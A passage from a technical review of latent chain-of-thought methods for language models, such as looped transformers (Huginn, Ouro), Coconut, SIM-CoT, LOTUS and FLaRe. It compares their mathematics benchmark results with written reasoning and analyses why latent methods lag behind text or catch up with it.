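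1. Two opening layers turn the input into vectors, e.
2. A block of four layers runs over and over. Each run takes e and the previous state and produces a new state, s_i = R(e, s_i−1). The first state, s_0, is random.
3. Two closing layers turn the last state into a prediction of the next token.

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though Huginn stores only eight. Training varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32, so the block had to learn to take its own output, a hidden state, as input.

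The loops clearly help. Geiping and colleagues trained a baseline with the same number of parameters as Huginn on the same data, but with only one pass through the block, and compared the two models after 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, Huginn scored 10.2% and the baseline 2.2%. The final Huginn scored 42.1% on GSM8K and 11.2% on MATH. Because the baseline used far less computation, the comparison can't show that loops are a better use of computation than extra layers.

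Huginn wrote out its reasoning in these GSM8K tests. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, stopped it from doing so with an instruction to give only the final answer and examples that did the same. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the same model at several depths without describing such a restriction, and its scores are close to those Huginn gets when it writes:

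| Loops per token | GSM8K, writing suppressed | GSM8K, *Late Entry* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | not reported |
| 8 | 4.5% | 26.7% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 4.9% | 39.1% |
| 64 | 4.7% | 39.7% |

Going from 8 to 64 loops adds 13 points when Huginn writes out its steps, but only 0.2 when it doesn't. The loops seem to help Huginn choose each written token well, but they don't replace the written steps.

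Huginn's low scores without written reasoning probably understate what it could do, because nobody trained it to answer immediately. GPT-2, with about a twenty-eighth as many parameters, scores 16.5% after such training. Fine-tuning Huginn the same way would give a fairer measure of what its loops can do alone.

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the loops. They used short problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, of which Huginn solved only 19%. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should become prominent before the final answer. In 67 problems it got right, both became prominent in the early loops, and the final answer was the more prominent of the two. The order often reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was revising its answer. Lu and colleagues also don't rule out reasoning that their tools can't detect.

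More loops can even reduce accuracy. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports that Huginn scored 69% on a test of carrying in arithmetic with 8 loops but 0% with 32 or more, because every input then led to the same wrong token.

Huginn can also start computing a new token from the previous token's last hidden state, which resembles a continuous thought. It does this without further training and then needs one or two fewer loops per token on average. This supports the idea that familiarity with hidden states matters, since ordinary models need training to take them as input. But Huginn still writes a token at every position, and Arike notes that the benchmark scores seem to come from runs without this feature.

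### Loops and writing together

In a comment on Arike's review, nostalgebraist asked whether latent reasoning and text chain-of-thought are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a model with more latent computation should gain less from writing out its reasoning. The commenter thought Huginn's results suggested they are complements, because its GSM8K score improved more than other models' scores did from the column of ordinary results to the one marked as chain-of-thought. Arike found it odd that the OLMo models used for comparison barely improved.

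This is probably because both columns include written reasoning. Lu and colleagues list Huginn's score from the first column, 38.1%, as its result with text chain-of-thought. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't measure the benefit of writing. Better evidence that loops and written reasoning complement each other is that extra loops improve Huginn's score much more when it can write.

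Ouro, the looped model family that Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced, is much stronger. Its models run all their layers four times for each token. After pretraining on 7.7 trillion tokens, the developers fine-tuned them on long written solutions to make the "Thinking" versions. The scores for these versions come from *Closing the Loop* (2026):

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
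| Ouro, base | 1.4 billion | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| Ouro, base | 2.6 billion | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Ouro-Thinking | 1.4 billion | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 94.8% | 96.0% |

In tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, the smaller base model beat Qwen3-4B, which scored 72.9% and 59.6% on the same benchmarks. The smaller model's results are excellent for its size, but they don't show mathematics done without writing, because the last stage of pretraining included questions with written solutions and fine-tuning added 3.5 million mathematics examples.

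An experiment on Ouro's memory suggests that even the base model relies on the text it writes. Ouro normally stores keys and values from all four loops. Keeping only the first loop's values for generated tokens cut the smaller model's GSM8K score from 78.9% to 18.7%. The change should hardly affect a model that answers immediately, because it would have almost no generated tokens to look back at.

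The Thinking versions also benefit from combining loops with writing. The smaller one solved 0.3% of AIME 2025 problems with one loop per token, 25.0% with two and 46.3% with four. It could write at every setting, but its writing was useful only with enough loops. This may be partly because it was trained with four loops, as its accuracy fell to 38.0% with eight.

Ouro's lead over ordinary models depends on the test conditions. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports 26.7% on AIME 2026 for the larger Ouro Thinking model after further reinforcement learning, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO. But *Closing the Loop* reports 82.4% on the same exam for the same Ouro model without the extra training. One possible reason for the lower scores is a short limit on response length, which would favor a model that does more computation per token.

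*Closing the Loop* also compares a looped model with ordinary models of 24 and 72 layers. After 419 billion training tokens, the looped model scored between the two on all 11 benchmarks, and it trailed the 72-layer model by a wider margin on mathematical reasoning. Reusing layers saves parameters, but this comparison does not suggest that it is especially good for mathematics.

Huginn and Ouro were pretrained with latent computation from the start and still depend on written steps. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that latent pretraining will shrink the gap, because both models were trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, including written derivations, and nothing in that training required the loops to perform the computation of several written steps. Hao and colleagues similarly say that nobody has yet explicitly optimized the latent spaces of such models for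 reasoning.

### Other changes to pretraining

Several other methods add latent computation to pretraining, but they provide less evidence about mathematics. PonderLM repeats its computation before predicting each token. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) reports that PonderLM models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, have average scores on general benchmarks 2.4 to 3.9 points higher than comparable ordinary models. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) extracts concepts from the hidden states of an existing model, then trains a new model to predict them and mix them into its own hidden states. The new model still learns to predict text, so this method also adds to text pretraining instead of replacing it.

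*Think before you speak* (2023) inserted pause tokens at random places in the pretraining text. These tokens have no meaning but give the model extra positions at which to compute. According to Hao and colleagues, this improved results on a variety of tasks, especially when fine-tuning also used pauses. In their own test, GPT-2 with pauses added only during fine-tuning on questions and answers scored 16.4% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% without pauses. Pretraining with pauses may be what makes the extra positions useful, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

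### Leaving the pretrained model alone

If a model's skill at mathematics comes from text pretraining, fine-tuning it to use continuous thoughts might damage that skill. Tire and colleagues' INTACT method avoids this by freezing the language model and training a separate encoder with 107 million parameters. The encoder takes the model's hidden states for the question and produces four vectors, which go into the model after the question. The model processes them, and the encoder uses the new hidden states to produce four more. After four rounds, or 16 vectors in total, the model writes the rest of its solution in ordinary text.

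The encoder first learns to make its vectors affect the model's later predictions in the same way as the written steps they replace. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers. These are the GSM8K results, beside text models that Tire and colleagues fine-tuned or took from earlier work:

| Model | Frozen, text only | INTACT | Fine-tuned on equations | Fine-tuned on full solutions |
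|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 81.8% |

The frozen 8-billion-parameter model often failed to stop after its answer, so its score of 78.4% with its usual chat format is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, fine-tuning on equations lowered accuracy for all three larger models by about 3 to 4 points, while fine-tuning on full written solutions raised accuracy for all four models. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to damage a model's skill. The format may not be the only reason for the difference, because the written solutions came from a different dataset that covered science and code as well as mathematics.

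This also limits how much of the gap such damage can explain. The text baselines for CODI and LOTUS train on the same equations as the latent models, so both kinds of model should lose some of their earlier skill. Damage could widen the gap only if models lose more of that skill by learning to use vectors than by learning to write equations. INTACT can't test this, because it has no version that reasons entirely in vectors.

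INTACT shows that a model pretrained on text can use vectors that were absent from its training, without changes to its weights, if another network learns to produce suitable ones. This is evidence against the strongest version of the unfamiliar-input explanation. SoftCoT, an earlier method that Tire and colleagues describe, also feeds vectors from a small assistant to a frozen model, which then reasons in text.

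It is less clear how much of the mathematics happens in the vectors. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, INTACT cut the average solution from 261 tokens to 195, so the model still wrote most of its reasoning as text. In a version trained on several subjects, Tire and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with 16 learned vectors that were the same for every question. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 70.9% with the fixed vectors, 71.1% with INTACT and 68.8% with neither. Most of INTACT's gain could therefore come from the vectors acting as a general prompt to answer well, without any calculation specific to the problem.

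Tire and colleagues point to another test in which the content of the vectors did matter. On the 8-billion-parameter model, inserting vectors made for a different question lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84.4% to 70.9%. But vectors from the wrong question could lower accuracy even if the right ones contain only a rough description of the problem, so the drop doesn't show that the vectors hold intermediate results.

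## Is the gap caused by weak training signals?

A text model and a Coconut model can start from the same pretrained network and train on the same worked solutions, but they learn from those solutions very differently. In text chain-of-thought, every token of the solution is a training target. On the grass problem, the text model gets a separate correction for the "4", the minus sign, the "2" and so on through all four equations.

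Coconut's continuous thoughts have no targets of their own, so training shapes them only through the text that follows. By the last stage of the curriculum, that text is just the answer, "300". Training then has to adjust six vectors of 768 numbers each using only that answer.

If this weak signal causes the gap, removing more of the written guidance should make latent models worse, and giving their thoughts better targets should bring the models close to text chain-of-thought. Both happen on grade-school problems, although some targets make the models worse.

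### Coconut without its curriculum

Hao and colleagues trained several reduced versions of Coconut on GPT-2. One skipped the curriculum and began at the last stage, so it learned only from questions and answers. Another kept the curriculum but used no continuous thoughts. A third kept the curriculum but replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens.

| Version | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline | 16.5% |
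| Thoughts, no curriculum | 14.4% |
| Curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6% |
| Curriculum, pause tokens | 24.1% |
| Curriculum and thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% |

Feeding back hidden states helps Coconut, but only when written steps guide the training. Without the curriculum, the model performs slightly worse with six thoughts than with none. The curriculum alone accounts for 5.1 points of Coconut's gain over the no-CoT baseline, the extra positions for 2.5, and feeding back hidden states for the remaining 10.0.

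Accuracy also fell on ProsQA without the curriculum, from 97.0% to 76.1%. Hao and colleagues had hoped that a model might discover good continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone, but they conclude that it still needs guidance.

Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of continuous thoughts per written step from zero to one and then two. They ran into instability at three, and suggest avoiding it by adding thoughts one at a time and removing less text at each stage.

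### Written steps or a gentle start?

A curriculum introduces the thoughts gradually, and it also keeps the later written steps as targets. Either could be what helps. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested the two separately on GPT-2:

| Training | Best GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no thoughts | 18.7% |
| Answers only, all thoughts from the start | 18.3% |
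| Answers only, thoughts added gradually | 18.7% |
| Curriculum with written steps | 31.2% |
| Text CoT | 43.1% |

Adding the thoughts gradually made no difference when the answer was the only target. The gain came from the written steps.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gradient at each thought, which shows how strongly the training loss responds to a change in that vector. When the model was trained only on answers, the gradient was much larger at the first thought than at the other five. They conclude that the model relied on a shortcut through the early positions and never learned to spread the computation over the whole chain. But the first thought can affect the answer both directly and through every later thought, so we would expect its gradient to be larger anyway. The accuracy scores are stronger evidence that the model learned to do little with the later thoughts.

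The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients, which become misleading when a new curriculum stage replaces words with vectors. Clearing these averages at each stage, as Coconut does, gave a score of 31.2%, compared with 24.7% when they were kept. Small training details like this could explain some of the large differences between laboratories' Coconut scores.

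### When the thoughts become alike

Wei and colleagues found that adding more continuous thoughts can make Coconut's training collapse, even though longer problems should benefit from them. Each latent step in their experiments had two continuous thoughts. Accuracy generally improved from one latent step to four, but with five, some training runs failed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

Wei and colleagues compared the vectors from a failed run with those from a normal run of the same size:

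| Model | Average distance between latent vectors | Average distance from the center of the word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Five latent steps, normal | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Five latent steps, failed | 4.2 | 39.4 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.8 | 29.8 |

In the failed run, the vectors had become nearly identical and had moved away from the region where word embeddings lie. When decoded through the output layer, they gave mostly numbers and almost no arithmetic operators. If a thought contains a 4 and a 2 but no operator, it could mean 4−2, 4+2 or 4×2.

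Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a training target for each step. Coconut's loss doesn't require the second thought to differ from the first, as long as the answer is right. The measurements don't prove this explanation, because a training failure with another cause might also make the vectors grow alike. The better evidence is that adding a target for each step prevents the collapse.

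That target is SIM-CoT's step supervision, in which a second language model has to write out the k-th step of the solution from the latent vector z_k:

step loss = −Σ log p(token t of step k | z_k, earlier tokens of step k)

The sum covers every token of every step. When the second model can't write "2/.5=4" from its vector, the error flows back into the main model and changes how it computes that vector. The second model isn't needed after training, so the finished model is as fast as before. With SIM-CoT, Coconut stayed stable with up to 16 thoughts, and on GPT-2 it outperformed text chain-of-thought.

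Adding a second model can help or hurt, depending on its size. On Llama-3.2-1B, a second model of the same size raised CODI's score from 52.7% to 56.1%, but a 3-billion-parameter model lowered it to 50.4% and an 8-billion one to 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes represent information in incompatible ways. A stronger model may also be able to guess the step from a poor vector, in which case training would do less to improve the vector.

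### Targets that make accuracy worse

A more detailed target doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of step supervision to their curriculum model, which had scored 31.2%. One pulled each thought towards the average embedding of the words in its step. The other, like SIM-CoT, required a decoder to write the step.

| Added to the curriculum | Best GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2% |
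| Match the step's average embedding | 23.2% |
| Write the step from one vector | 34.9% |
| Write the step from two vectors | 39.1% |

Training continuous thoughts to match the average of each step lowered accuracy by 8 points. An average discards word order, so 12/4=3 and 3/4=12 have the same average. To test the effect of this loss, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the answer from the averages of the correct steps. It reached only 41.2%, less than a text model that had to work out the steps itself. Even a continuous thought that matched its target exactly would therefore have lost much of the solution.

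Because the decoder writes the step, the model can store the information in the vector in any form the decoder can recover. Using two vectors per step instead of one added another 4.2 points. When Chen and colleagues used one vector for every written token, accuracy approached that of text chain-of-thought but did not pass it. Without the curriculum, adding the decoder left accuracy at 18.2%.

They also froze each finished model and trained a separate network to reconstruct the written steps from its thoughts. The models with the most recoverable steps were also the most accurate, and recovery got worse from the first thought to the sixth. This fits the idea that better-supervised thoughts carry more of the solution, but all the models tested were versions of GPT-2.

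Step supervision with so few vectors does not close the gap on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, CODI with SIM-CoT still trails text chain-of-thought by 9.2 points.

### LOTUS gives every written token a position

LOTUS, which Fan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, comes much closer. It combines step supervision with a looped transformer and many more latent positions:

1. The model reads the question once and stores its keys and values.
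2. After the question come 150 latent positions, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one step of the solution, and all the positions go through the network together.
3. The program adds each position's hidden state to its starting embedding and runs all 150 positions through the network again. The finished model does six of these loops.
4. The model writes the answer, using the hidden states from the last loop.

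In symbols, with E for the starting embeddings and h(t) for the hidden states after loop t:

h(t) = f(E + h(t−1), question)

During training, the final hidden states also go through the model's ordinary output layer. Position j in block i has to predict token j of step i. On the grass problem, leaving aside the brackets around each equation, the first block has to predict "4", "−", "2", "=" and "2", while the second predicts 2/.5=4. Positions left over at the end of a block have no target. The total loss is:

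loss = answer loss + 0.05 × average loss over the solution's tokens

This is close to the supervision a text model gets, but a text model is given the correct earlier tokens when it learns to predict the next one, while LOTUS has to predict all the tokens at once from its own hidden states. The loops make this possible, because once the first block has computed 4−2=2, the second can use the result in a later loop. At test time, LOTUS never turns these hidden states into words.

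LOTUS still depends on earlier methods. Training starts from a model that has already learned text chain-of-thought, and it follows a version of Coconut's curriculum. Each epoch replaces one more written step with a latent block and adds one more loop, up to six blocks and six loops.

### How close LOTUS comes to text

On GSM8K, LOTUS recovers nearly all the benefit of written reasoning at every size tested:

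| Model | No-CoT | Text CoT | LOTUS | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.7% | 44.1% | 106% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 95% |

The gap at 3 billion parameters is about 20 of the 1,319 problems, and adding CODI's loss reduces it to 0.9 points. Against Kuzina and colleagues' higher text score of 73.2%, LOTUS trails by 3.2 points, still less than half of KaVa's gap. LOTUS also does well on problems unlike its training data, scoring 75.7% on SVAMP, compared with 71.0% for text, and 16.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 17.0% for text.

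The result holds when the training solutions are full sentences. For this test, Fan and colleagues doubled the width of each block to 50 positions:

| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on sentences | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Text CoT | 68.41% |
| LOTUS | 68.13% |
| KaVa | 60.0% |
| CODI | 55.9% |
| PCCoT | 47.6% |

LOTUS is about four problems behind text here, which is well within the variation between training runs.

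Its reasoning also runs 2.5 times as fast as text chain-of-thought with equations and 6.9 times as fast as text chain-of-thought with sentences, because the wider blocks barely slow it down. Including the time to read the question and write the answer, it is 2.1 times as fast as text chain-of-thought with equations.

### Dividing the credit

LOTUS changes the architecture, the number of positions and the training signal together, so its success could come from any of them. Fan and colleagues changed the supervision while keeping the rest of the 3-billion-parameter model the same:

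| Training signal for the latent positions | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None, only the answer loss | 63.3% |
| CODI's loss | 64.4% |
| A decoder that writes each step | 69.9% |
| A target token for each position (LOTUS) | 70.0% |

Without step supervision, LOTUS already beats CODI with SIM-CoT (62.3%) and recovers 75% of the benefit of text chain-of-thought. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from its architecture and curriculum. Adding the token targets improves accuracy by 6.7 points and raises the recovered benefit to 95%, closing most of the remaining gap with text.

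Fan and colleagues describe the 63.3% model as using Coconut-style training in a looped architecture, though, so it still had the curriculum of written steps. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it would have done much worse without those steps. The ablation measures only what token targets add to a curriculum, so it understates the total effect of supervision.

At 3 billion parameters, it makes little difference whether the targets come through the model's own output layer or a separate decoder. On GPT-2, however, the decoder version scored 35.5%, compared with 44.1% for standard LOTUS.

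Accuracy also rose with the number of positions per step, from 49.7% with one to 67.5% with five, 68.4% with ten and 70.0% with 25. Fan and colleagues conclude that one position is too narrow for this kind of supervision, but the low score also reflects a nearly useless target. LOTUS cuts each step off at the width of its block, so with one position the only target is the step's first token. In this dataset that is normally the opening bracket, which is the same for every step and contains no mathematics. CODI with SIM-CoT, whose single vectors each have to encode a whole step, does much better.

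The number of loops had the largest effect. Fan and colleagues trained separate models with fewer loops, and also took the finished six-loop model and stopped it early:

| Loops | Trained with this many | Trained with six, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The second column of scores shows that the later loops are useful, as expected on problems where each calculation depends on the previous one. A seventh loop didn't help. The first column probably exaggerates how much depth is needed. The model trained with two loops scores far below both the no-CoT baseline and the six-loop model stopped after two. So too little computation can't be the only reason for its 14.6%, and training itself must have gone wrong. Two loops may be too few to meet the token targets, and trying to meet them may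 have damaged the model's ability to answer.

### Hidden states that follow the written solution

When Fan and colleagues applied the logit lens to LOTUS's final hidden states, the most probable token matched the reference solution at 70.9% of supervised positions, and the reference token was among the top five at 85.8%.

The states do more than reproduce a memorized solution. In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The reference solution counts the sprints, 3\*3=9, and then multiplies by 60. LOTUS's first two blocks instead contain 3\*60=180 and 180\*3=540, which is equally valid. Fan and colleagues tested this systematically on 341 training problems that have a second correct solution missing from the training data. Of the numbers that appear only in the second solution, 64.0% were in the top five at some latent position. Unrelated numbers were much less probable.

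Both losses are necessary for this. A model trained only on the answer ranked the reference token first at 9.4% of positions, and a model trained only on the solution tokens did no better, at 9.1%. The second result is surprising because predicting those tokens was that model's only task. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss makes the blocks form one coherent solution. Their results don't rule out that training with the token loss alone failed.

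As with CODI, correct intermediate values don't guarantee a correct answer. In a problem about a download that restarts partway through, the hidden states contain 80, 100, 40 and 20, which are most of the numbers the solution needs. But the last blocks contain several different totals, and the model answers 180 instead of 160.

LOTUS shows that a model can solve short problems about as well in vectors as in text, at least up to 3 billion parameters, so the use of vectors was not itself the reason earlier methods did worse on GSM8K. LOTUS is much weaker evidence on whether a few vectors can replace a long solution, because it has a position for every written token. It therefore lacks the compression that made Coconut attractive, and saves time instead by working on all the tokens in parallel.

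It also needs a written solution, divided into steps, for every training problem, and writes out any steps beyond the sixth as text. A competition solution with thousands of tokens would need thousands of positions and perhaps many more loops, since the standard recipe uses one loop per step. Fan and colleagues list an adjustable number of blocks and loops as future work.

### Learning the targets first

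Another way to give latent vectors a target is to have one model compress written solutions into vectors, then train a second to produce those vectors from the question. FLaRe, the method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, does this with only eight vectors per solution.

An encoder based on Llama-3.2-1B turns the equations into eight vectors of 512 numbers, and a decoder based on Llama-3.2-3B learns to turn them back into text. The reasoning model, also Llama-3.2-1B, then learns to reach these vectors from random noise. Training mixes a correct set of vectors z with noise ε:

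z_t = (1 − t)ε + tz

The model takes the question and this mixture as input and predicts z − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct vectors. At test time it starts from pure noise, moves towards a solution in 20 steps, and then generates the answer. FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of text chain-of-thought at about a quarter of the latency, and uses far fewer positions than LOTUS.

The target vectors have to be easy for the reasoning model to produce as well as informative. Increasing the number of vectors from 8 to 32 let the decoder reproduce 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. Across 66 versions of the encoder and decoder, how well they reproduced solutions had almost no correlation (−0.12) with the accuracy of the reasoning model's decoded solutions. Training the encoder and decoder with deliberate errors and noise made them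 reproduce solutions less exactly but raised accuracy, probably because the reasoning model could then miss its targets slightly and still produce usable output.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with the amount of the solution recoverable from the thoughts, but the two measurements differ. Chen and colleagues measured thoughts that a model had produced itself. FLaRe's reconstruction score measures how much of a known solution the target preserves, before the reasoning model has tried to produce that target. A very exact target contains more details that the model can get wrong.

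FLaRe's models also can't use everything in their vectors. In the version that scored 47.1% by answering directly, decoding the same vectors into a written solution gave the right answer 53.2% of the time. The decoder is a larger model and writes one token at a time, so it may have corrected some errors. Even so, some vectors contained enough information for a correct solution, and the reasoning model failed to use it.

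Unlike LOTUS, FLaRe can continue learning from problems that have only a final answer. In a second stage of training, it generates several thoughts for each new question and decodes them. Those that lead to the right answer become new targets. FLaRe therefore needs fewer written solutions, but it still has to learn from some first, and it can only learn from new problems that it sometimes solves.

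### Longer solutions

Most of these results come from solutions of about 25 tokens. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compares methods on solutions of increasing length. Its method, C-MTP, gives every latent vector a direct target. It divides a written solution into groups of two to four tokens and uses the average embedding of each group as one latent vector. The model learns to predict which tokens are in the next group. At test time it samples as many tokens as a group contains, averages their embeddings and feeds the average back.

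These are the results on Llama-3.2-1B, with groups of two tokens for C-MTP and the best number of thoughts for CODI:

| Test and type of training solution | Tokens per text solution | Text CoT | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations | 27 | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K, sentences | 70 | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| GSM8K, a model's own explanations | 174 | 44.0% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
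| MATH | 350 | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |

The better latent method keeps 86% of the text score with equations. With the model's own longer explanations, it keeps 80%, and only 42% on MATH. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, both latent methods scored between 14% and 15% on MATH, while text scored about 53%. Yerram and colleagues conclude that tests on short equations overstate how useful latent methods are.

C-MTP's results show that giving every vector a training target isn't enough on longer solutions. To find out why, Yerram and colleagues fed the trained models the correct vectors for the whole solution, so the models only had to write the answer. On the sentence version of GSM8K, accuracy rose to about 95% with groups of two tokens and 88% with groups of four. Averaging a few tokens therefore loses little information, unlike averaging a whole equation. Most of the errors arose while the model was producing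 the vectors, often starting in the arithmetic. C-MTP is always given correct earlier vectors in training but has to rely on the ones it produced at test time, so one wrong number can make the rest of the solution wrong.

A text model has the same mismatch between training and use. C-MTP has the further problem of selecting each token in a group independently of the others, which makes a malformed number or equation more likely. LOTUS avoids the mismatch in its latent positions because it works from its own hidden states in both training and use.

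A shortage of training data may also explain part of the collapse on MATH, which has far fewer problems than GSM8K-Aug. Yerram and colleagues had each model write solutions to the MATH training problems and kept only the correct ones. The Llama model solves only about a quarter of such problems, so the latent models probably had far fewer examples to learn a new way of reasoning from. The text model had little to learn, since it scored 24.0% before this training and 23.8% after.

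Yerram and colleagues found that even in the large grade-school dataset, GSM8K-Aug, more than half of the problems share just 100 structures, with different stories and numbers. When they held some structures out of training, CODI solved 27.1% of the unfamiliar three-step problems and 13.8% of the four-step ones, while C-MTP solved 42.9% and 24.0%. Direct targets seem to help a model learn calculations it can recombine, whereas CODI seems to rely more on familiar patterns.

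Fan and colleagues did not test LOTUS on MATH or on unfamiliar problem structures. LOTUS's result with full sentences suggests it can handle wordier solutions, but those solutions still describe the same short calculations.
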